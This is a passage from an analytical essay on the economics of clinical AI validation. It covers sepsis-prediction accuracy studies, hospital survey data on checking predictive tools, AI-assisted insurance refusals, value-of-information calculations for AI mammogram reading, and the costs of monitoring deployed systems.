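Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best choice even in the long run. That is true of the first row, but in the second almost everything is fully automated, because millions of users share the cost of development. Companies that sell the same software to hundreds of hospitals are somewhere between the two. The second row also assumes that one system works equally well for everyone, which the record of hospital software gives reason to doubt. (The fall from 23% in the 2024 model to about 11% for a single firm in the 2026 model is not a trend, since the two models work differently.)

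To set the accuracy each task requires, Li and colleagues asked people familiar with the job how often employees usually make mistakes. A firm in the model has to match that rate and gains nothing by beating it. But two X-ray readers with the same error rate can make very different errors, and ordering a needless second X-ray does less harm than missing a tumour.

Li and colleagues also assume that, under partial automation, staff make up whatever accuracy the software lacks, but they cite research that casts doubt on this. In one experiment, showing AI predictions to radiologists did not always make their diagnoses more accurate, and in other work people made less effort when they saw that the AI was confident. American radiologists may also have made less effort when they used CAD.

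### Who pays for the errors

A real firm can also buy less accurate software and put up with the mistakes. How many it will tolerate depends on who pays for them:

Cost to the firm = price + (errors × harm per error × share of the harm the firm pays for)

Suppose a chain of private clinics reads 10,000 scans a year. Each serious error causes $10,000 of harm, including the patient's lost health. The chain pays for a tenth of that harm, because most patients never find out about the error or never sue.

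| | Price per year | Serious errors | Cost to the clinics | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff | $300,000 | 60 | $360,000 | $900,000 |
| Basic software | $50,000 | 100 | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Better software | $150,000 | 50 | $200,000 | $650,000 |
| Best software | $400,000 | 40 | $440,000 | $800,000 |

The clinics buy the basic software, which is the worst of the four options when everyone's costs are counted. Patients and the public would choose the better software, but not the best, because preventing the last ten errors costs $250,000 and avoids only $100,000 of harm.

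Liability law can move clinics toward the choice that is better for the public. If clinics had to pay for more than 20% of the harm, 50 fewer errors would save them more than the extra $100,000 that the better software costs, and they would buy it. But patients can sue only over errors they know about, and someone whose illness the software missed may not know that the clinic used any software. Liability can also discourage clinics from measuring their error rates, since the results could be used as evidence against them.

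Insurance against such claims helps if the premium depends on the error rate. In the example, the basic software leads to $50,000 more in compensation each year than the better software. If the premium reflected this difference, clinics would see the cost before anyone was harmed. An insurer that charges the same premium whatever software a clinic uses removes the incentive to choose the better software. Even an accurate premium covers only the compensation that patients win, which is a tenth of the harm.

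A regulator can set a limit on errors, which works even if no patient ever sues, but the limit has to be the right one. A maximum of 50 errors would lead the clinics to the better software, while a maximum of 40 would force them to buy the best and cost everyone $150,000 more. All three remedies depend on somebody knowing the error rate. Without validation, the clinics can't tell whether they have bought the basic software or the better one.

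### Whether checking can keep up

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the range of work AI can do cheaply grows faster than the range people can afford to check. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can.) The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on experienced people's time and on how long the consequences take to appear.

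Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm has good private reasons to use AI unchecked on these tasks, because it keeps the savings while others bear most of the harm. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short code, which a person can check in seconds. They also expect people who can check AI's work to become scarcer, because junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

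The argument is weaker for software that does the same task repeatedly, such as an AI reader of mammograms, because buyers can learn how often it is wrong by checking a sample of its results. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 randomly chosen cases, whether the system handles ten thousand cases a year or ten million. If hospital records already show what happened to the patients, a computer can do most of the comparison. Checking costs more when buyers have to repeat it for every site, update and group of patients, or when the errors that matter are rare. The argument applies better to AI agents that do a different job each time, because a sample of their past work is a weaker guide to how they will do on the next task.

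Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI, the obvious way to reduce the cost, gives false confidence because the two systems may share blind spots. How much this matters depends on how many they share. Suppose a system misses 500 of 10,000 cases of a disease and a second system checks the ones it cleared. If the second also misses 5%, independently of the first, both miss 25 cases. If the second shares the blind spots behind half of the first system's misses, and misses 5% of the rest, both miss about 260. Testing both systems on the same patients can measure the overlap. People and AI seem to have usefully different blind spots, since in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD each found some cancers that the other had missed. That result doesn't show whether two AI systems built from similar data would differ in the same way.

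### The alert that came with the record software

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic Systems' sepsis warning tool before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, so a reliable warning would be valuable. Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released the tool in 2018. It calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from information already in the patient's record.

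*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

| Result at the University of Michigan, 2018–19 | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Tool raised an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Alert was right | 843 (12% of alerts) |
| Sepsis the tool missed | 1,709 (67% of cases) |
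| Sepsis the tool caught where doctors had not given antibiotics in time | 183 |

Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach one they were not already treating promptly. The model's AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is chance), substantially worse than Epic had reported.

Epic's own analysis was not necessarily wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that they and Epic had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital comparing only the published accuracy figures would not have noticed the difference in definitions.

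Its staff wouldn't have noticed from using the tool either. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, doctors and nurses see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how the tool performs across thousands. The tool's accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside validations with AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The tool did worse where a good warning would be especially useful, in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

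In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. The first outside validation at multiple health systems appeared almost four years later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. In the table, the cut-off is the score at which the tool catches 60% of sepsis cases.

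| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old version at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the people it flagged had sepsis. The new version also warned staff earlier than they would have acted anyway, typically by 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

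But a hospital can't simply copy another's cut-off score. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37 instead of 14, the tool would have missed more sepsis there. For the figures in the last column, Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from that hour unless a count is available. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the tool gave no reliable warning for them.

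Every site had adjusted the tool to its own patients, so the results are weak evidence for hospitals that skip this step. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions side by side without showing staff the scores, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the original.

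### Which hospitals check

The US government pays for a yearly survey of whether hospitals have tested their predictive tools on their own patients. In 2023, 61% of hospitals using such tools had checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. For 2024, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% had checked most or all of their tools for accuracy, 57% had checked them for bias, and 58% monitored them after launch.

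| Hospitals that checked most or all of their predictive tools, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Customers of the leading record supplier | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other suppliers | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The improvement in accuracy checks came from hospital groups, where the share that ran them rose by ten percentage points in a year. Among independent hospitals, it fell from 44% to 41%. Paige Nong, who led the analysis of the 2023 data, told the University of Minnesota that well-funded hospitals can design tools for their own patients and test them, while poorer ones buy "off the shelf". *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review published in October 2026, reports that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to oversee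 AI continuously.

A lack of resources also keeps hospitals from using the tools at all. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, but 86% of those in groups did. Multiplying each figure by the share of those users that hadn't confirmed checking most of their tools gives about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all hospitals in groups. A patient at either kind of hospital is therefore about equally likely to be treated where most tools may be unchecked. Most American hospitals belong to groups, so most of the hospitals that hadn't confirmed these checks do too.

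These are the hospitals' own answers. Only about half of hospitals responded, and nobody verified how good the checks were. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, yet 15% of respondents at hospitals using predictive AI said they did not know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy.

Generative AI, which writes notes, letters and summaries, has spread faster than predictive AI did. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. Use of generative AI built into the record system, the only kind counted in 2024, rose from 32% that year to 61% in 2025. The most common use is drafting notes from a recording of the consultation. These notes are easier to check than a risk score because a doctor can read and correct them, but the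 check depends on the doctor actually reading them.

Some hospitals that adopted generative AI early did not consistently test their predictive AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) examined whether hospitals consistently tested their predictive tools for accuracy, for bias and after launch. After adjustment for other differences between hospitals, those that did all three were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI than to be using it. The published shares imply that among early adopters that also used predictive AI, 47% did all three checks consistently and 23% did none. Hospitals that did none were usually slow to adopt generative AI too, so early adoption alone doesn't show that a hospital is careless.

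Since June 2026, the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, has offered certification for hospitals' AI practices. Its standards cover validating and monitoring safety, but certification is voluntary (HIT Consultant, 2026). Hospitals with the fewest staff to run checks are probably also the least able to spare people to apply.

### When the saving comes from refusing care

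A hospital treats the patients its software misjudges, so it bears some of the consequences, but an insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment saves the price of that treatment. Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve some treatments in advance, and several use software to help decide.

Appeals are meant to correct wrong refusals. In 2023, private insurers running Medicare plans refused about 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in whole or in part, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals and won 81.7% of those appeals, so insurers reversed fewer than one refusal in ten. The high success rate suggests that many refusals were wrong, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate can't be applied to refusals that nobody appealed. The figures cover all prior authorisation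 decisions, whether or not insurers used AI.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the estimates to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing doesn't prove that software caused the increase. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened to patients whose care ended early, and an insurer has little reason to collect that information.

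Medicare now requires private plans to consider each patient's circumstances, and they can't refuse coverage based solely on an algorithm. But human review may not be much of a safeguard. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim refused through one automated system. Cigna said the system handled simple claims for treatment that patients had already received.

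Saving money can also distort a tool that was not designed to refuse anything. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses, using past health spending as a measure of how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues examined its results for 49,618 patients. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores and selected them for help less often. The algorithm could have passed a check of how well it predicted spending, and only a comparison with the patients' actual health revealed the harm.

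Medicare itself is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Technology companies review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of keyhole knee surgery. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent.

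The case for the pilot is that some of this care is useless or fraudulent, and refusing it protects patients as well as taxpayers. Medicare's annual spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, far more than growth in the number of wounds could explain. As safeguards, only a qualified clinician can refuse care, Medicare adjusts the companies' pay based on quality, and emergency care is exempt.

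Paying a company for the spending it prevents still gives it the same incentive as the clinics in the earlier example, because it earns money from a wrongful refusal unless somebody discovers the mistake. If the company keeps 10% of the price of each $5,000 treatment it prevents, it earns $500 per refusal. If Medicare finds one in ten wrongful refusals, the penalty for each one it finds must exceed $5,000 to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. Finding them requires following patients who were refused treatment and never appealed. The pilot makes this research easier than usual because Medicare has records of similar patients in the other 44 states for comparison.

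### Is cheapness itself the cause?

None of the hospital surveys recorded what a tool cost, so they can't directly show whether cheap tools get less validation. Studies of FDA-authorised AI devices have the same limitation. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024) examined 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 43%. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 950 devices, of which 60 accounted for 182 recalls, meaning cases where the maker corrected or withdrew the product. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

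The last figure could mean that investors push companies to sell too early. It could also mean that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. Recalls are an uncertain guide in any case, because a bad product may never be recalled if nobody uses or monitors it.

Weak market-entry rules explain much of the missing evidence, even without considering price. Most AI devices enter the American market after their makers show that they are similar to an earlier device, which seldom requires a clinical trial. Epic released its sepsis alert without any FDA authorisation. The makers of Sepsis ImmunoScore did obtain authorisation, and *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an AUC of 0.81 when they tested it on patients from outside the group used to develop it. That is no better than the second Epic alert achieved at the four health systems, although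 the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Authorisation gave buyers an outside result to look at, though it did not make the product more accurate.

Bundling is harder to separate from cheapness. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used tools from the supplier of their records system. Hospitals that build their own tools are more likely to test them than those that use a supplier's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This may be because tools that cost little extra escape scrutiny, or because staff who can build a tool can also test one. But customers of the leading supplier, who are the most likely to adopt AI, check their tools more often than other hospitals do, so bundling does not always lead to neglect.

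Buyers may adopt even an expensive system without good evidence. American clinics did this with computer-aided detection (CAD), which earned them a fee for each use. The NHS, which paid no such fee, tested CAD first and kept its second reader.

A low price could still matter in its own right. Checking a tool on local patients takes about the same staff time whether the tool is cheap or expensive, so the check makes up more of a cheap tool's total cost and can use up the whole saving. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing tools of different prices within the same hospital, where the staff and the money available for checking are the same.

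## What further validation costs and when the calculation values it

A hospital that tests an AI system on its own patients pays for the test even if the test finds nothing wrong. Health economists use a method called value of information to decide whether such a test is worth its price. They estimate how much better off decision-makers would be, on average, if they settled an uncertainty before deciding. Safety evidence about an AI system can be worth nothing on this calculation if the system saves a lot of money.

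### When more evidence is worth buying

In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that a health system should choose the option with the highest average net benefit, even if its lead could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for more research. By this reasoning, the possibility that chance explains the fall in interval cancers in the MASAI trial is no reason to reject AI-supported reading, though it may be a reason to fund another trial.

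Research is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If a hospital would buy the software whatever a study found, the study has no value for that purchase. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define an upper limit, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the average gain from removing all uncertainty:

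EVPI = average net benefit if the buyer could pick the best option in every possible case − net benefit of the option that is best on average

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is E[max NB] − max E[NB], where NB is the net benefit of each option, E is the average over all possible cases, and max is the highest value among the options.

No real study removes all uncertainty, so analysts can also calculate the expected value of sample information, which is the average gain from a study of a given size and design. This gain is per person, so they multiply it by the number of people the decision will affect. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, for example, counts five years of future patients. The study is worth funding if the total gain is greater than its cost.

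### How a large saving makes safety evidence worthless

Suppose there is a 10% chance that reading mammograms with AI reduces the average woman's health by 0.004 QALYs, about a day and a half of full health, and a 90% chance that it does no harm. These odds are invented. The loss would be severe, since Pharoah and colleagues put the whole benefit of breast screening at about 0.0056 QALYs per woman. At £20,000 per QALY, the loss is worth £80 per woman. The table takes its savings from Hill and Roadevin and omits the small health gains in their model.

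| Per woman, compared with two human readers | One human plus AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Result if AI does no harm (90% chance) | £31.07 better | £159.55 better |
| Result if AI loses 0.004 QALYs (10% chance) | £48.93 worse | £79.55 better |
| Average result if the NHS adopts it now | £23.07 better | £151.55 better |
| Average result if the NHS knows the truth first | £27.96 better | £151.55 better |
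| **EVPI** | **£4.89** | **£0** |

Based on the average result, the NHS would adopt one human reader plus AI. If it knew that the bad case was true, it would keep two human readers and avoid a loss of £48.93 per woman. The bad case has a one in ten chance of being true, so knowing whether it is true is worth £4.89 per woman, or about £0.8 million for the 163,016 women whom the NHS invites for the first time each year. A real study would be worth less because it could be wrong. One with an 80% chance of detecting the harm and a 5% chance of a false alarm would be worth about £2.52 per woman, or £410,000 per yearly cohort.

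AI alone passes the economic test even in the bad case. The NHS would adopt it either way, so the calculation assigns no value to the same knowledge about the same harm.

Safety evidence is worth most in this example when the saving is £8 per woman, which equals the average harm (10% of £80). The decision is then evenly balanced, and perfect information is worth £7.20. As the saving grows beyond £8, that value falls steadily, reaching zero at £80.

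Hill and Roadevin's results lead to a similar conclusion without invented odds. AI alone was the best option in practically all of their simulations, so knowing every input exactly would almost never have changed the choice. When they excluded AI alone, one human plus AI was best in 88% of runs, so better information could have changed the decision in the other 12%.

The answer also depends on the chance of harm, which nobody has measured. If that chance is 10%, perfect information about one human plus AI is worth £3.7 million in the example, over five yearly cohorts discounted at 3.5% a year. This is much less than the £11 million that Hill and Roadevin give as the cost of the EDITH trial. If the chance of harm is 30%, the information is worth about £11 million.

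### Valuing validation without counting money

Analysts can also leave money out. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, did this for a model that predicts which patients will die within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors would give stronger treatment to anyone whose predicted risk was above 2%. That cut-off implies that missing one patient who will die is as bad as treating 49 others unnecessarily, which gives a measure of benefit in patients instead of pounds:

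Net benefit = share of patients rightly treated − (share treated unnecessarily ÷ 49)

In a validation sample of 500 patients, using the model was better than treating everyone, by the equivalent of 2 more patients rightly treated per 1,000. To test this result, Sadatsafavi and colleagues redrew the sample at random 10,000 times, and treating everyone was better in 24% of the redrawn samples. Across all of them, the average loss from the remaining uncertainty was the equivalent of 0.5 patients rightly treated per 1,000. With 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, that is 400 patients a year who would miss the treatment they needed. They thought further validation seemed justified, partly because it often reuses existing data and so isn't very expensive. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) extends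 the method to estimate the value of a validation study of a given size.

This version leaves out wages, so savings on wages can't outweigh errors. A hospital can use it to judge whether a tool is good for its patients. But it can't show whether the money spent on validation would do more good elsewhere, which value-of-information analysis was designed to measure.

### Adding the missing uncertainties

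A value of zero may only mean that the model is incomplete. Hill and Roadevin, for example, did not model software updates or a change in overdiagnosis. Including these would raise the value above zero only if they reversed the decision in some plausible case. For AI alone, the harm would have to exceed the break-even loss of about 0.008 QALYs, which is more than the estimated benefit of screening itself.

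Uncertainty about the saving is more likely to matter. Suppose AI alone is equally likely to save £159.55 or £14 per woman, the lower figure being roughly what it would save if a human reading cost £5. Suppose also that there is still a 10% chance of an £80 harm, unrelated to the saving.

| What the NHS learns first | Worst news it could get | Average result of adopting AI alone after that news | Value of the information |
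|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether AI does harm | It does | £7 better | £0 |
| Only how much AI saves | It saves £14 | £6 better | £0 |
| Both | It does harm and saves £14 | £66 worse | £3.30 per woman |

Neither piece of information can change the decision by itself, but the two together can, and are worth about £540,000 per yearly cohort. An analyst who calculated the value of a safety study alone would find that it was zero. The NHS would do better to measure the harm and the saving in the same study, as EDITH is designed to do.

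This reply is attractive mainly because it keeps everything within one calculation, but somebody has to estimate the probability of harms that nobody has studied. A company selling the software will probably choose a lower probability than a patients' group would. Publishing the estimate at least gives the two sides a specific number to argue about.

### A safety standard before the economic test

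Another reply is to set a minimum safety standard and compare costs only among systems that meet it. A screening programme might require proof that AI doesn't increase interval cancers by more than a set percentage, and reject any system without that proof, however much it saved. Regulators already apply a standard of this kind, but mainly to how a product performs for its stated purpose, which may not show what will happen when a programme removes a human reader.

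The best argument for a separate standard is that the people who bear the risk don't benefit from the saving. A woman whose cancer the software misses has not agreed to be worse off so that the NHS can treat someone else, and she probably doesn't know how many people read her mammogram.

Economists would answer that the standard harms patients too. According to Hill and Roadevin, using AI alone would save the NHS £26 million a year. At £20,000 per QALY, that money would buy 1,300 QALYs for other patients. In the invented example, delaying the use of AI alone by a year would spare women an expected loss of 65 QALYs (a 10% chance of losing 652). On those figures, the standard does more good than harm only if less than 5% of the saving would have reached other patients. That is possible, since freeing staff time does not automatically free money, but the condition is hard to meet.

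Delay can also harm the women the standard is meant to protect. In Hill and Roadevin's model, one human plus AI prevents 39 breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women invited. The whole programme does about as much screening in a year as one yearly cohort receives in its lifetime, so a year's delay would lead to about 64 more deaths if the model is right. The present system may also get worse in the meantime. Hill and Roadevin cite a forecast that the shortage of consultant radiologists will grow from 29% to 39% by 2029, and some screening services already send mammograms elsewhere because they can't read them all.

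Stricter standards cause longer delays. To rule out an increase in harm half as large, a trial needs about four times as many participants. MASAI had almost 106,000 women and was designed to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, so ruling out a 10% rise would require roughly 420,000. A very strict limit would also hold software to a higher standard than people, because radiologists already differ considerably in how many cancers they find.

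A programme can reduce the cost of delay by allowing supervised use during the study and setting a stricter standard where no person checks the result. In the earlier example, postponing one human plus AI for a year would cost £23.07 per woman, nearly five times the £4.89 that perfect information is worth. The benefit would cover that cost only if the findings guided the treatment of almost five later cohorts. If the NHS used the system during the study, it would avoid most of the cost, but women in the first cohorts would bear the risk.

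### Counting severe harms more heavily

A health system could instead keep a single calculation and give extra weight to QALYs that a new system takes away. In the example, a weight of 2 would be just enough to make AI alone fail in the bad case. With a weight of 3, perfect information about the harm would be worth £8.05 per woman, or £1.3 million per yearly cohort, instead of nothing.

The Office of Health Economics (OHE 2016), a research organisation, considered whether NICE should be more cautious about uncertain products than the averages suggest. It found evidence that people are very slightly averse to risks to their health, but not enough to justify changing NICE's decisions. A weight of 2 or 3 would therefore need some other justification.

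Software errors may be shared across sites. A faulty update could affect every screening unit on the same day, whereas thousands of human readers make different mistakes. A health service can rely on gains and losses to average out over many small, unrelated decisions, but a nationwide software fault is a single large loss. This is a reason for extra caution about national adoption, but a much weaker reason for caution about a trial at a few sites.

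A weight also has to apply to both sides of the comparison. Human readers miss dangerous cancers too, and patients elsewhere in the NHS may die because money went to screening. If analysts gave all these deaths the same extra weight, much of the advantage for human readers would disappear. A safety standard is easier for doctors and patients to understand, because committees can state it in terms of missed cancers instead of hiding it in a multiplier.

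### Software that changes after the appraisal

All these calculations assume that the software in use is the same software that researchers studied. NICE asked its Decision Support Unit, a research group at the University of Sheffield, to consider what happens when the two differ. The university's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)* explains that NICE has mostly assessed fixed algorithms but expects to assess general-purpose models soon.

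The resulting report, *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), defines frontier AI by how it behaves in use. Its effects depend on how a hospital sets it up, and it can change substantially after installation. (Hill also led the breast screening model.) The main example is an assistant built into patient records. One hospital may use it to draft notes that a doctor must check and sign, while another lets the same product fill in the record and start follow-up actions. A fixed program that does one task, such as flagging a collapsed lung on an X-ray, would not usually count. Most AI mammogram readers are closer to this kind of program, but they also receive updates and need their cut-off scores reset.

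Evidence about such systems routinely goes out of date, because the supplier may update the model, its instructions, the documents it draws on or its safety controls, sometimes without giving it a new version number. A review on a fixed date is a poor safeguard, because the important change may come the month after the appraisal. The review may also never happen. Hill and colleagues say that NICE often used to promise a review after a set period in its appraisals, but seldom carried one out.

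They propose tying NICE's guidance to a particular version, set-up and use. Developments such as a new group of patients, more freedom to act without a doctor, or signs of harm in routine use would then trigger a review. The rules for what counts as an important change are hard to write, because suppliers may make updates quietly to avoid a new assessment if the rules are too strict, and the software can gradually change until the evidence no longer applies to it if they are too loose.

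Hill and colleagues also want economic models to include the recurring costs of keeping a system safe, such as monitoring, audits, cybersecurity, tests of updates and staff retraining. They judge how easily NICE could adopt each proposal.

| Proposal | How feasible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Include costs over the system's whole life in economic models | High | Little: NICE already does this for other services |
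| Tie guidance to a version and use, with triggers for review | Moderate | Agreeing which changes matter |
| Approve conditionally, with rules for stopping | Moderate | More monitoring and more frequent reviews |
| Require a detailed description of the system | Low | Suppliers don't provide consistent information |
| Require a plan for testing and reporting changes | Low | NICE would need a way to track updates |
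| Count the costs of procurement, cybersecurity and assurance | Low | They vary between hospitals and over time |
| Build a team with the necessary range of expertise | Low | It would take money and years of development |

Some of the easier proposals depend on the harder ones. NICE can't tie guidance to a version without a detailed description of that version, and a model of lifetime costs needs figures for assurance that hospitals don't yet collect in a comparable form. The proposals come from the researchers, and NICE doesn't have to adopt them.

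Frequent software updates also reduce the value of research. In the breast screening example, perfect information is worth £0.8 million per yearly cohort. If a new version replaces the software after two years and the old results don't apply to it, the information is worth only about £1.6 million in total. A supplier could make a trial more valuable by keeping a version in use longer, or by showing with stored images that the new version behaves like the old one.

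### What checking costs, and who pays

Few economic studies include the cost of checking AI. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI in which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% operating costs. Wang and Wang also looked for the cost of monitoring in real hospitals and found no estimate that another hospital could use. Even the price of the software may be an assumption. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a Korean model of AI in intensive care, uses a figure of about $890 per admission that the developer supplied.

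The available figures suggest that the licence is often the smaller part of the cost of using AI. In Hill and Roadevin's model, it makes up about a third of the cost of AI per mammogram. The rest covers computing, governance and staff oversight, and would come to £7.6 million a year across England, though only part of that would pay for monitoring. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts the licence for one radiology product at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, before deployment costs.

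Staff account for much of the remaining cost. *Paying for clinical AI* describes an American health system that gave 2,400 clinicians software for drafting notes, at no apparent extra cost per user. A team of ten handled installation, training and support. If each team member cost $100,000 a year, the team would add about $400 per clinician annually. For hospitals that run AI on their own computers, the same article cites salaries above $100,000 and servers costing more than $200,000. Some hospitals also let the supplier use patient records to develop products as part of the deal.

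Monitoring can be worth the expense. Wang and Wang describe UW Health, a hospital group in Wisconsin, where the accuracy of diagnosis codes in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. Staff noticed the fall in their weekly performance reviews, redesigned the template and retrained users. Without those reviews, the errors could have gone on for months. But finding a fault helps only if someone has the time and authority to fix it. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, based on interviews with 16 radiologists, found few robust monitoring systems and a lack of resources to run them. Most of those who did monitor their AI reviewed past cases by hand.

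Local validation requires especially large samples in breast screening because cancer is rare. A screening unit needs roughly 290 cancers to measure a sensitivity of about 75% to within five percentage points. At the Swedish rate of 8 cancers per 1,000 women, including interval cancers, that means about 36,000 mammograms with complete follow-up. An average British unit would need more than a year's records. A small unit that screens 5,000 women a year would need seven years' worth, and would probably have changed its software by then.

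Local work can improve a tool as well as test it. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, a study of software that predicts infections after surgery, found that updating the model with a hospital's own data made it significantly more accurate at two similar hospitals. It also describes collecting and cleaning the data as labour-intensive, and each site has to repeat this work.

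If each hospital has to pay for its own checks, too few will be done. Suppose a hundred equal screening units shared the £0.8 million that perfect information is worth for one cohort. Each unit would gain £8,000, so none would pay for a £100,000 study, although the study would be well worth that to the country. Each unit would also prefer to wait for another to do the work. The supplier has enough at stake to pay for a study, but it loses sales if the results are bad, and it can choose which results to publish. This is a strong case for a national health service or group of hospitals to fund shared studies, with each site running a smaller check that its machines and patients don't produce unexpected results.

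Professional bodies have begun to share some of the work of validation. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) lists services from the American College of Radiology that let hospitals test software on their own images and monitor its results, though hospitals still need staff to use these services.

### Shared testing of tuberculosis software

Software that looks for tuberculosis (TB) on chest X-rays shows that cheap AI can still be tested. Researchers in this field call it computer-aided detection, but it scores the whole X-ray, as newer AI mammogram readers do. If the score is above a cut-off, health workers send the person for a sputum test, which looks for the bacteria.

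The World Health Organization (WHO) examined the software before many countries adopted it. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three independent evaluations covering three products. Their methods differed too much for WHO to combine the results, so it reported accuracy as ranges. In its guidelines, WHO (2021) then made a conditional recommendation that countries may use the software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

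Delay would have put lives at risk here. TB killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024, and many places with a lot of TB have few people trained to read X-rays. The realistic alternative to the software is often a long wait or no reading at all, so even imperfect software could help. The sputum test also catches most false alarms before anyone starts treatment, but it doesn't help people with TB whom the software misses.

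Independent testing continued after 2021. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (2024) compared 12 products on the X-rays of 774 South Africans, a third of whom had TB. The best two had an AUC near 0.9, five scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and at least three were below 0.8. A buyer who chose on price alone could easily have bought one of the weaker ones. The right cut-off also differed between products and between versions of the same product.

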